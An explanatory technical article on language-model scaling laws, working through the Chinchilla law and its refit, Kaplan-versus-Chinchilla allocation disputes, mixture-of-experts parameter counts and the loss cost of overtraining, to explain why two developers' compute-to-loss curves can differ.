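# Why two AI developers need not share one compute-to-loss curve: overtraining, data limits and distillation

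## What is the compute-to-loss curve, and when would two developers share one?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, its developer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the network to predict each token from the ones before it. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many pretraining runs to relate the size of a run to how well the finished model predicts.

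Analysts often use scaling laws to convert a difference in chips into a difference in model quality. Suppose one developer (the leader) has ten times the chip budget of another (the follower). Analysts use the law to estimate how much ten times the computation would reduce prediction error, and they treat that reduction as the leader's advantage. This estimate is sound only if both developers are on the same compute-to-loss curve.

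### The quantities

A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The amount of training text, D, is the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the model sees it. The token ratio is D divided by N. Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the training run.

These three are tied together. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the cost of one token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs 2N operations. The backward pass, which finds out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much. That makes 6N operations per token, and for the whole run

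C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The approximation is good. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared it with a full count of operations for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The approximation applies to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding tables, which turn tokens into vectors, out of N, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes both conventions. The tables are a small part of a large model's parameters.

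Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and the loss is the average of these errors, in nats per token. A model with a loss of 1.92 nats is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^1.92, or about 6.8, equally likely tokens. The 6.8 is the model's perplexity, so loss is also called log-perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes loss as a metric for comparing developers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, written for Anthropic by Jared Kaplan (2026), agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

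### The Chinchilla law and its refit

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To the final losses they fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model or dataset, because even an ideal predictor can't fully predict text. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training it on a finite number of tokens. Their sum is the reducible loss. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test it.

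They estimated the best division of compute between N and D in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, trained models of many sizes at each, and fitted a parabola to estimate the size with the lowest loss. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in this parabola method. Third, they fitted the formula itself, using a numerical optimiser to find the five constants that brought the logarithm of the predicted loss closest to the logarithm of the observed loss. They started the optimiser from a grid of initial guesses and measured error with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers.

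In the test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every subset of a large collection of test texts.

The published constants were nevertheless wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the data points from the vector graphics of a figure in the original paper, reading each loss off the colour of its dot. They dropped five outliers with very few tokens per parameter and fitted the same formula to the other 240:

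| Constant | Refit (standard error) | Original fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.8172 (0.03) | 1.6934 |
| A | 482.01 (124.58) | 406.4 |
| B | 2085.43 (1293.23) | 410.7 |
| α | 0.3478 (0.02) | 0.3392 |
| β | 0.3658 (0.02) | 0.2849 |

Hoffmann and colleagues made two mistakes. They averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the quantity being minimised so small that the optimiser stopped before reaching the minimum, as one of their lead authors has confirmed. They also rounded the constants in print. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The published results already gave reason for doubt. The original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the two other methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The confidence intervals were also so narrow that justifying them would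 have taken about 600,000 training runs.

The refit agrees with the other two methods and has held up since. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in the original paper are ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the choice of reading doesn't significantly change any of the five constants. The large standard error on B matters less than it seems, because a larger B with a larger β gives nearly the same penalty over the range of the data.

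### The best split and the frontier curve

The Chinchilla law describes a surface, with one loss for every pair of N and D. Getting a curve in C alone requires an assumption about how developers choose N and D, usually that they choose the pair with the lowest loss for a given C.

Fix C. Then a choice of N settles D, because D = C/(6N), and the reducible loss depends on N only:

A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

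As N grows, the size penalty falls, and the data penalty rises because fewer tokens remain affordable. At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero. Taking the derivative and multiplying through by N gives the condition

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

In words: at the best split, a model that is 1% larger and sees 1% fewer tokens gains as much on the size penalty as it loses on the data penalty. Combining the condition with ND = C/6 and solving gives the compute-optimal split:

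optimal N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)),

optimal D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)),

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). With the refitted constants the exponents are 0.51 for N and 0.49 for D, so a developer with more compute should enlarge the model and the data almost in step.

Now put the optimal N and D back into the law. N^α grows as C to the power αβ/(α+β), and so does D^β. Both penalties therefore shrink at the same rate, and their shares of the reducible loss stay fixed, at β/(α+β) for size and α/(α+β) for data (*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) uses this to convert between the surface and the curve). What remains is the frontier curve:

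L(C) = E + K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β),

where K collects the constants. The refit gives γ = 0.178.

The exponent is easier to understand through its reciprocal, 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, which *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) derives for a law of the same shape. To halve the reducible loss, a developer must halve both penalties. That takes 2^(1/α), or 7.3, times as many parameters and 2^(1/β), or 6.7, times as many tokens. Since compute is proportional to the product of parameters and tokens, it takes about 49 times as much compute.

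### A leader and a follower on one curve

Let the leader have 6 × 10^24 FLOP for training and the follower 6 × 10^23. If both choose the compute-optimal split, the refitted law gives these values:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 |
| Parameters | 240 billion | 74 billion |
| Training tokens | 4.2 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Token ratio | 17 | 18 |
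| Size penalty (nats) | 0.053 | 0.080 |
| Data penalty (nats) | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Reducible loss (nats) | 0.1035 | 0.1561 |
| Loss (nats) | 1.9207 | 1.9733 |

So a tenfold advantage in compute lowers the loss by about 0.053 nats. The example illustrates the law and does not describe any current model. The follower is close to Chinchilla, a model from 2022.

With a tenfold difference in compute, the developer with less compute has 10^0.178, or 1.51, times the reducible loss of the other at any scale, but the gap in nats shrinks as both budgets grow. If both budgets were ten times larger, the gap would be only 0.035 nats, because both developers would have less reducible loss left.

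The gap of 0.053 is fairly stable across fits. The original constants, though flawed, would have given 0.067. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits the frontier of the same Chinchilla experiments with γ held at a theoretical value of 1/6, and its constants imply 0.059. The gap is more stable than the reducible loss itself because E cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. The standard error on E alone, 0.03 nats, is more than a quarter of the leader's reducible loss.

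Extrapolation is the greater worry, because the leader's budget is 2,000 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, which was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the Chinchilla law to two newer sets of runs and predicted larger runs outside them, with mean errors of 2.5% and 5.2% of the loss. At a loss of 1.92, even 2.5% is 0.048 nats, nearly the whole gap between leader and follower. An error that shifts both predictions in the same direction mostly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, but the two shifts may not be equal.

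The frontier curve can also be read backwards, from a loss to an amount of compute. The compute-equivalent of a model is the compute at which the frontier curve reaches the loss that the model has. For a model with reducible loss R, in nats, it is

6 × 10^24 × (0.1035/R)^5.61 FLOP,

where 5.61 is 1/γ. A compute-optimal model has a compute-equivalent equal to the compute that went into it. For other models the two differ, and Gopher is a convenient case. Its 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens took about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The refitted law gives it a reducible loss of 0.182, which the frontier curve reaches at 2.5 × 10^23. By this measure DeepMind got half of its compute's worth, because the model was too large for the text it saw.

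The high power in the formula turns a small error in measuring loss into a sizeable error in compute-equivalents. A difference of 0.001 nats corresponds to about 5% of compute near the leader's position and between 3% and 4% near the follower's.

### Conditions for sharing the curve

Two developers share one compute-to-loss curve if they follow the same rule for splitting compute between model size and training data, have enough fresh text, use the same training recipe, measure loss on the same text, and take no help from another developer's model. The derivation above uses each of these conditions at a specific step.

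A rule for splitting compute between parameters and tokens reduces the surface to a curve. A developer who overtrains, using more tokens per parameter than is optimal, gets a higher loss than the frontier at the same compute. Two developers who depart from the optimum by the same factor still share a curve, though it lies above the frontier. Videau and colleagues report that frontier laboratories project their large runs from curves in compute alone, usually at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Each curve is a slice through the surface, so two laboratories that use different ratios, or disagree about where the optimum lies, extrapolate along different slices.

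Fresh text matters because the data behind the law do not cover repeated tokens. The law has a single D, which counts a token the model sees for the fifth time the same as a new one. But Hoffmann and colleagues trained every model for less than one epoch, or one full pass over the unique tokens available, and they state their findings for that case only. In the example, the leader needs 4.2 trillion unique tokens and the follower needs 1.4 trillion. If each had 2 trillion available, the follower would still be on the curve and the leader would not.

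The constants A, B, E, α and β, and therefore the curve, depend on the training recipe: the architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and training text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* fits a curve to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with a frontier exponent of 0.110. On that curve, ten times the compute divides the reducible loss by 1.29, against 1.51 in the example. The Kempner Institute's *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* compared models of equal size and token count trained on different data, and found that the exponent for one dataset was typically 0.88 to 1.13 times the exponent for another. The rule for splitting compute between model size and training tokens seems to carry over better. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on web text and on computer code,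 the exponent for optimal model size was 0.50 and 0.53 respectively, close to the 0.49 of their main dataset.

The choice of test text can affect the loss more than compute does. Chinchilla's loss, in bits per byte of text, ranges from 0.34 on computer code to 1.11 on mathematics problems. The tokenizer also affects the loss, because loss is an average per token. If two models predict a document equally well but one model's tokenizer splits it into 10% fewer tokens, that model's loss per token is 11% higher, because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens. At the leader's loss, that difference is 0.21 nats, four times the gap that a tenfold difference in compute produces. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that some of their constants depend on vocabulary and tokenization and have no fundamental meaning. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that training data and tokenizer are the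 main influences on how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another. Measuring loss per byte instead of per token removes the tokenizer problem, but the loss still depends on the text.

This matters for the loss figures that developers have begun to publish. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's figures come from a fixed set of held-out text taken from the company's own codebase. They are suitable for comparing OpenAI's models with one another, but not with another developer's models whose loss was measured on other text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, names differing tokenizers, training regimens and datasets as an obvious problem with using the metric across companies.

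Finally, the law assumes that a model learns only from the text it reads, and that 6ND covers all the computation behind its loss. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), breaks both assumptions. Those outputs can carry more information per token than ordinary text, and the student's C does not include the compute that went into the teacher. Some developers avoid distillation. Microsoft AI (2026), in the technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, gives as a design principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". A follower that does learn from the leader's model may have a lower loss than the law predicts from the follower's own compute.

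## Do developers agree on the best split between model size and data?

Two developers share a compute-to-loss curve only if they divide compute between parameters and tokens by the same rule. The obvious rule is the compute-optimal split, which developers have to estimate from training runs far smaller than the one they are planning. Published estimates differ on how many tokens per parameter are best and on whether that number changes as compute grows.

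### Kaplan against Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the optimal numbers of parameters and training tokens grow as C^0.73 and C^0.27, where C is training compute. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.5. With ten times the compute, a developer following Kaplan's rule would build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens. Under Hoffmann's rule, both would grow 3.2-fold. With a thousand times the compute, the model would grow 155-fold under Kaplan's rule and 32-fold under Hoffmann's.

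Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) write in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and of several later models. Under that law, the token ratio falls by a factor of 2.9 with every tenfold increase in compute. If Hoffmann and colleagues are right, the law gives the best split at only one level of compute, and when two developers above that level both follow it, the one with more compute wastes a larger share of its compute.

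Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their result differed from that of Kaplan and colleagues because of the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every run, so a short run ended before the rate had fallen much. Two studies from 2024 tested this explanation and found that it accounts for little of the difference.

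*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes the difference instead to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embedding tables because models of different depths then fell on a single trend. But their models were small, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and at around 10 million parameters the tables make up half of the total. The study assumes the refitted Chinchilla law is true, counts parameters without embeddings, simulates 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes, and fits a power law to the best of them. The resulting exponent is 0.78, or 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants. So even if the Chinchilla law held exactly, counting parameters as Kaplan did at those sizes would give nearly Kaplan's exponent. Five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.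 When the learning rate was tuned, changing its schedule moved the exponent only between 0.46 and 0.49.

Porian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They reproduced Kaplan's method with models of 5 to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text, then removed its peculiarities one after another, in over 900 training runs:

| Set-up | Exponent of N, OpenWebText2 | Exponent of N, RefinedWeb | Range of optimal token ratios, RefinedWeb |
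|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay fitted to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The starting values are close to 0.88, Kaplan's estimate before a calculated correction for batch size brought it to 0.73.

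The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understates the computation by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues also used the same warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from zero, for models of every size. It lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At low compute the best run would have ended before the warmup did, so small models needed extra tokens to get through it. Kaplan and colleagues also used batches of half a million tokens, which left small runs with only a few hundred steps.

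All of these faults hurt small runs most. Correcting the warmup and the optimiser settings lowered the loss substantially at small scales but only marginally at larger ones. A fault whose effect shrinks with scale changes the slope of the fitted line, which leads to a large error when a developer extends the line to a big run. Learning-rate decay, by contrast, lowered the loss at every scale but barely changed the best split.

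Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced the same kind of tilt by corrupting the parameter counts of the Chinchilla models and refitting the law. Multiplying every count by a constant changed the optimal token ratio but left it flat across compute budgets. Adding a constant made the ratio rise with compute, and subtracting one made it fall, as omitting the embeddings did in Kaplan's estimate. The largest constant they tried was about 40 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest Chinchilla model.

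### The optimum depends on the data

An exponent near 0.5 means that the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant as compute grows, but it doesn't determine the ratio. The familiar value of 20 comes from DeepMind's data and training recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its 2024 paper *DeepSeek LLM* that the optimum shifts with the dataset. As *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* summarises the finding, developers with cleaner text should put more of any extra compute into parameters. DeepSeek's researchers suggested that this might explain part of the difference between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results.

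A larger comparison found a different ratio but no such shift. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports results from over 500 models trained on 11 datasets, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and 1.1 to 152 billion tokens. The datasets came from two recent web collections, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC, using several methods of selecting documents. The optimum was typically 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, with no significant trend in compute, and the selection methods gave similar ratios within the uncertainty. The constants fitted to unfiltered Nemotron-CC imply about 12 tokens per parameter at 6 × 10^18 FLOP and about 10 at 6 × 10^21, so careful filtering can't explain why the ratio fell below 20. The architecture, tokenizer and optimiser settings also differ from DeepMind's, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

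For the follower in the running example, with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter means a model of 71 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A ratio of 11 means 95 billion parameters and 1.0 trillion tokens. The two models would have almost the same loss, since loss changes slowly near the optimum. The disagreement matters more for the overtraining factor, which is a model's token ratio divided by the compute-optimal ratio at the same compute. A model trained on 200 tokens per parameter is overtrained by a factor of 10 if the optimum is 20, and by a factor of 18 if it is 11.

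### The Skaling law: coupling size and data

The Chinchilla formula, which some of the estimates above rely on, adds a size penalty to a data penalty. It therefore implies that adding a billion parameters to a model lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is trained on 10 billion tokens or 10 trillion. Videau and colleagues at Meta tested this in 2026 without assuming any formula. They took a published grid of training runs called Farseer, fitted small polynomials to groups of neighbouring runs, and estimated how the benefit of extra parameters changes with the amount of data. The benefit changed throughout the grid, contrary to the Chinchilla formula, and was usually larger when models were trained on more text.

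Their Skaling law allows for this with one more constant:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla law. Kaplan and colleagues had used an outer exponent as well, but they tied it to the exponents inside the brackets, whereas here all three are free. To see what k does, call the sum in brackets u. The reduction in loss from a small increase in N is proportional to

u^(k−1) × αA/N^(α+1).

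If k is below 1, the factor u^(k−1) grows as u shrinks. More data shrinks u, so each added parameter helps more. On the Farseer runs, k is 0.41, so halving u makes an added parameter help about 1.5 times as much.

Videau and colleagues compared the Skaling law with the additive law on two grids of training runs. Farseer has 404 runs, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 1 to 512 billion tokens. Their own SK-Grid has 134 runs, with models of 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters. They held back the largest models and the longest runs, fitted both laws to the rest, and used them to predict the held-back losses. On Farseer, the mean error for larger models fell from 1.48% of the loss with the additive law to 0.47% with the Skaling law, and for longer runs from 1.98% to 0.88%. The gain was less consistent for runs that were both larger and longer than the fitted ones. The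 error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on SK-Grid, which had only three such runs, and from 2.5% to 2.3% on Farseer, which had seven. On the original Chinchilla runs, k is 0.77, which is closer to additive, and the two laws predict about equally well.

The coupling does not change the formula for the best split. Whichever N and D make u smallest also make u^k smallest, so the optimal token ratio still changes with compute as

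C^((α−β)/(α+β)).

But fitting the data with a free k also changes the other constants, which moves the optimum. Fitted to the Farseer runs, the Skaling law has α = 0.32 and β = 0.39, so the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters falls as compute grows, roughly as C^−0.11. Under the additive law, fitted to the same runs, the ratio rises slightly, as C^0.03. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the optimum is 20 to 40 tokens per parameter under the Skaling law and about 380 under the additive law. A developer with that budget would train a model of about 330 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens if they followed the Skaling law (at a ratio of 30), or one of 94 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens if they followed the additive law.

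The figure of 380 comes from fitting Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the Farseer runs; they did not recommend it. The same formula gives about 17 tokens per parameter at this budget when fitted to the Chinchilla runs, so the Skaling law is closer to the old rule of 20 than the additive law is on the same data.

The tenfold disagreement at 2 × 10^25 FLOP depends on a long extrapolation. Videau and colleagues describe that budget as one order of magnitude beyond the data, but the largest run in the Farseer grid used 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, about 5,000 times less. Within the grid, they also estimated the optimum directly from the slopes of the loss surface. Two methods gave a ratio of data to model size that falls as C^−0.14 and C^−0.15, which supports the direction of the Skaling law and means that the optimal N grows as about C^0.57. *Neural Scaling Universality* groups the same runs by compute,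 finds the best model size in each group, and reports that it grows as C^0.5, which means a constant ratio. An exponent of −0.14 changes the ratio by only a factor of three across the whole Farseer range, so experiments on this scale leave room for both results, even though they lead to very different models at the frontier.

The direction also varies. On SK-Grid, α is larger than β, so the Skaling law's optimal ratio rises with compute, roughly doubling between 10^21 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Videau and colleagues conclude that coupling changes the allocation at large scale, in a direction that depends on the data and architecture. They add that learning rate and batch size can alter both the apparent coupling and the optimal ratio. Two developers who each fit the law carefully to their own runs could therefore choose quite different ratios, and both could be right for their own recipe.

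### Different constants can fit the same runs

Even fitting one formula to one set of runs may not settle the constants. Videau and colleagues had this problem with the irreducible loss, E, which on Farseer is 0.45 under the additive law and 0.03 under the Skaling law. They don't take the lower value as evidence that loss can fall almost to zero. None of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so a slowly shrinking penalty is hard to distinguish from a fixed floor.

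Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much such ambiguity affects predictions from the ordinary five-constant Chinchilla law. They took four published sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data and those for Meta's Llama 3, and fitted the law to each using Hoffmann and colleagues' standard method. Then they searched for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well, and compared the predictions at up to 300 times the largest training compute, always at 20 tokens per parameter. Depending on the set of runs, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a target loss.

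Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search that proves how low the fitting error can go by ruling out whole regions of constants. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above that minimum, which left room for many other fits that were equally good. Better optimisation narrows the range but may not eliminate it. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the minimum still differed 75-fold in the compute they predicted for a given loss.

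These are the extremes among acceptable fits, so typical errors are smaller. They concern the loss at a fixed ratio, but the best ratio depends on the same constants, A, B, α and β, so a developer who reports a single optimum from a single fit is probably overstating what the runs establish. The compute-equivalents in the previous section are also uncertain, because they extrapolate a single fit far beyond its runs.

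### Mixture-of-experts models have two token ratios

So far N has been a single number, but a mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, total and active. Each layer of an ordinary transformer, the standard architecture for language models, contains a feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many such networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The total parameters include all the experts, while the active parameters are only those used to process one token.

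Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has 47 billion total parameters and about 13 billion active ones, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Training such a model on 1 trillion tokens would use 21 tokens per total parameter, or 77 per active parameter. The model would look compute-optimal by Chinchilla's rule if all its parameters were counted, but overtrained on almost four times the recommended number of tokens if only the active ones were.

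Active parameters determine the training compute. The run would take about 6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion, or 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Using the total parameter count in 6ND would overstate this by a factor of 3.6. Recent scaling studies avoid this problem by measuring computation directly. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) replaces C = 6ND with C = M × D, where M is the training computation per token. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) calculates M as six times the active parameters plus the computation for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. Both exclude embeddings from the count, as Kaplan and colleagues did.

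It is less clear which parameter count belongs in the formula for loss. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical upper bound on the model's error, with three parts. The first shrinks as active parameters increase. The second is proportional to active parameters divided by the number of training examples. The third comes from learning to route, and it rises with the number of experts used per token but only logarithmically with the number available. Without the routing part, the error falls with more data at the same rate as in a dense network, and the number of active parameters takes the place of N. But this is only an upper bound, and a real model's loss may depend on other things as well.

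Experiments suggest that the best split depends on the task. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) measured task performance instead of loss, and compared models by tokens per total parameter. On tasks that rely on memorised facts, performance kept improving as models gained total parameters relative to their data. On reasoning tasks, accuracy peaked near 20 tokens per total parameter and declined on both sides. The number of experts active per token also changed these results, so neither the total nor the active parameter count was enough to explain them alone.

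A published token ratio for a mixture-of-experts model therefore means little unless the developer states whether it counted total or active parameters. Even two developers with the same ratio, by either count, may be on different compute-to-loss curves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that Mixtral matches the quality of Llama 2 70B, a dense model from Meta, with less than a fifth of the active parameters and therefore less than a fifth of the computation per token. If a follower uses mixture-of-experts models and the leader uses dense ones, part of the leader's advantage in chips only offsets its less efficient architecture.

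## How much loss does overtraining cost?

Overtraining produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run but has a higher loss than the developer could have reached with the same training compute. We can calculate the difference with the Chinchilla law.

### Deriving the penalty

If a compute-optimal model's parameters are divided by √m and its training tokens are multiplied by √m, the compute, 6ND, stays the same, but the number of tokens per parameter rises by a factor of m, the overtraining factor. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) substitutes these values into the scaling law. The size penalty, A/N^α, grows by a factor of m^(α/2), and the data penalty, B/D^β, shrinks by a factor of m^(β/2).

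Since the size and data penalties make up β/(α+β) and α/(α+β) of the reducible loss at the best split, overtraining multiplies the reducible loss by

F(m) = (β × m^(α/2) + α × m^(−β/2)) / (α + β).

If α = β, both shares are one half and the expression becomes

F(m) = (m^(α/2) + m^(−α/2)) / 2 = cosh((α/2) × ln m),

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, a U-shaped curve with its lowest point, 1, at m = 1.

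The curve is flat near the optimum because the first-order changes in the two penalties cancel there, which leaves

F(m) ≈ 1 + (αβ/8) × (ln m)².

With the refitted constants, αβ/8 is 0.016, so doubling or halving the token ratio from its optimum raises the reducible loss by only 0.8%. Far above the optimum, the data penalty can't fall much further, while the size penalty grows by 49% with every tenfold increase in m.

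On the frontier curve, a model with F times the optimal reducible loss has a compute-equivalent of C/F^(1/γ). The divisor, F^(1/γ), is the factor by which overtraining wastes compute. The refitted constants, with 1/γ = 5.61, give these values:

| Overtraining factor m | Size penalty multiplied by | Data penalty multiplied by | Reducible loss multiplied by | Compute wasted by a factor of | Loss added at 6 × 10^24 FLOP (nats) |
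|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.75 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 0.66 | 1.08 | 1.6 | 0.009 |
| 30 | 1.81 | 0.54 | 1.19 | 2.6 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 2.23 | 0.43 | 1.35 | 5.4 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 3.32 | 0.28 | 1.84 | 31 | 0.087 |

At 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a developer with m = 100 trains 24 billion parameters on 42 trillion tokens, instead of 240 billion on 4.2 trillion. This raises the loss from 1.921 to 1.957 nats. A compute-optimal model would reach 1.957 nats with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

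The formula also applies to models trained on too few tokens, for which m is below 1. For Gopher, m is about 1/17, and the formula gives the same twofold waste as the earlier calculation.

If a developer instead fixes the model's size and keeps adding tokens, the loss keeps falling but never goes below E + A/N^α. Under the refitted law, a model therefore cannot match a compute-optimal model more than 6.8 times its size, however much text it is trained on. Once the data penalty is nearly gone, further tokens add compute but barely lower the loss, so the waste factor grows almost in proportion to m.

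The waste factor depends on the optimal token ratio, which is uncertain. For a model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, the factor is 5.4 if the optimal ratio is 20 and 8.8 if it is 10.

### Parallel curves

F(m) does not depend on C, so if a developer holds m fixed, its reducible loss falls with the same exponent as the frontier but stays higher by a constant factor. On logarithmic axes, the curves for different values of m are parallel straight lines.

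Gadre and colleagues tested this with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They searched 435 small configurations for ones that worked well at 20 tokens per parameter and kept four, the largest with 411 million parameters. They trained these four at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter on each of three text collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb), leaving out runs that would have needed repeated text. They also trained some larger models. Between 20 and 640 tokens per parameter, the reducible loss did fall along nearly parallel lines.

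As a harder test, they used five small runs to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute as the five runs together. They fitted a version of the law with α = β, and only one of the five runs was overtrained, an 11-million-parameter model at 320 tokens per parameter. The prediction was off by 0.7%, or about 0.018 nats. According to their constants, spending the same compute on training at 20 tokens per parameter would have given a loss about 0.11 nats lower, so the error was about a sixth of the overtraining penalty.

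Their constants also give an independent check on the penalty. Moving from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter at equal compute raises the reducible loss by 17% to 18% on each of the three collections. The refitted Chinchilla law gives 20% for the same 32-fold change, assuming 20 tokens per parameter is optimal.

The predictions were less reliable in other cases. For the same 1.4-billion-parameter model, the error reached 15.4% when the test text came from RedPajama, the collection it was trained on. The model did better than predicted, perhaps because a longer run is more likely to include near-copies of the test text. Errors were also often large when models trained on C4, which is filtered for English, were tested on computer code.

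The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters was also uncertain. Models at 10, 20, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter all lay close to the frontier, as expected if the optimum is flat. The fitted constants put the best ratio between 3.4 and 7.4, yet models at a ratio of 5 did not follow the trend. Gadre and colleagues suggest that this mismatch arose because they fitted only runs at 20 or more tokens per parameter and tuned training settings only at 20. A fit can evidently predict the loss of overtrained models well and still misplace the optimum from which m is measured.

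Two developers with the same overtraining factor, m, are on the same curve and waste the same share of their compute, so the ratio of their compute-equivalents equals the ratio of their actual compute. If their overtraining factors differ, they are on different curves, and comparing their actual compute is misleading. For example, a developer with m = 100 needs 3.4 times as much compute as one with m = 10 to reach the same loss.

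If α and β differ, the optimal token ratio changes with compute, so a developer who always trains at 200 tokens per parameter does not keep m quite constant. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the optimal ratio changes by only about 6% for every tenfold increase in compute. The problem is larger for a developer who trains models of several sizes on the same number of tokens, because the smallest model is the most overtrained and each model is on a different curve.

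### Extreme token ratios

Hoffmann and colleagues trained almost all their models on fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, which is five times the optimum of about 20. The penalties in the table for m above 5 are therefore extrapolations.

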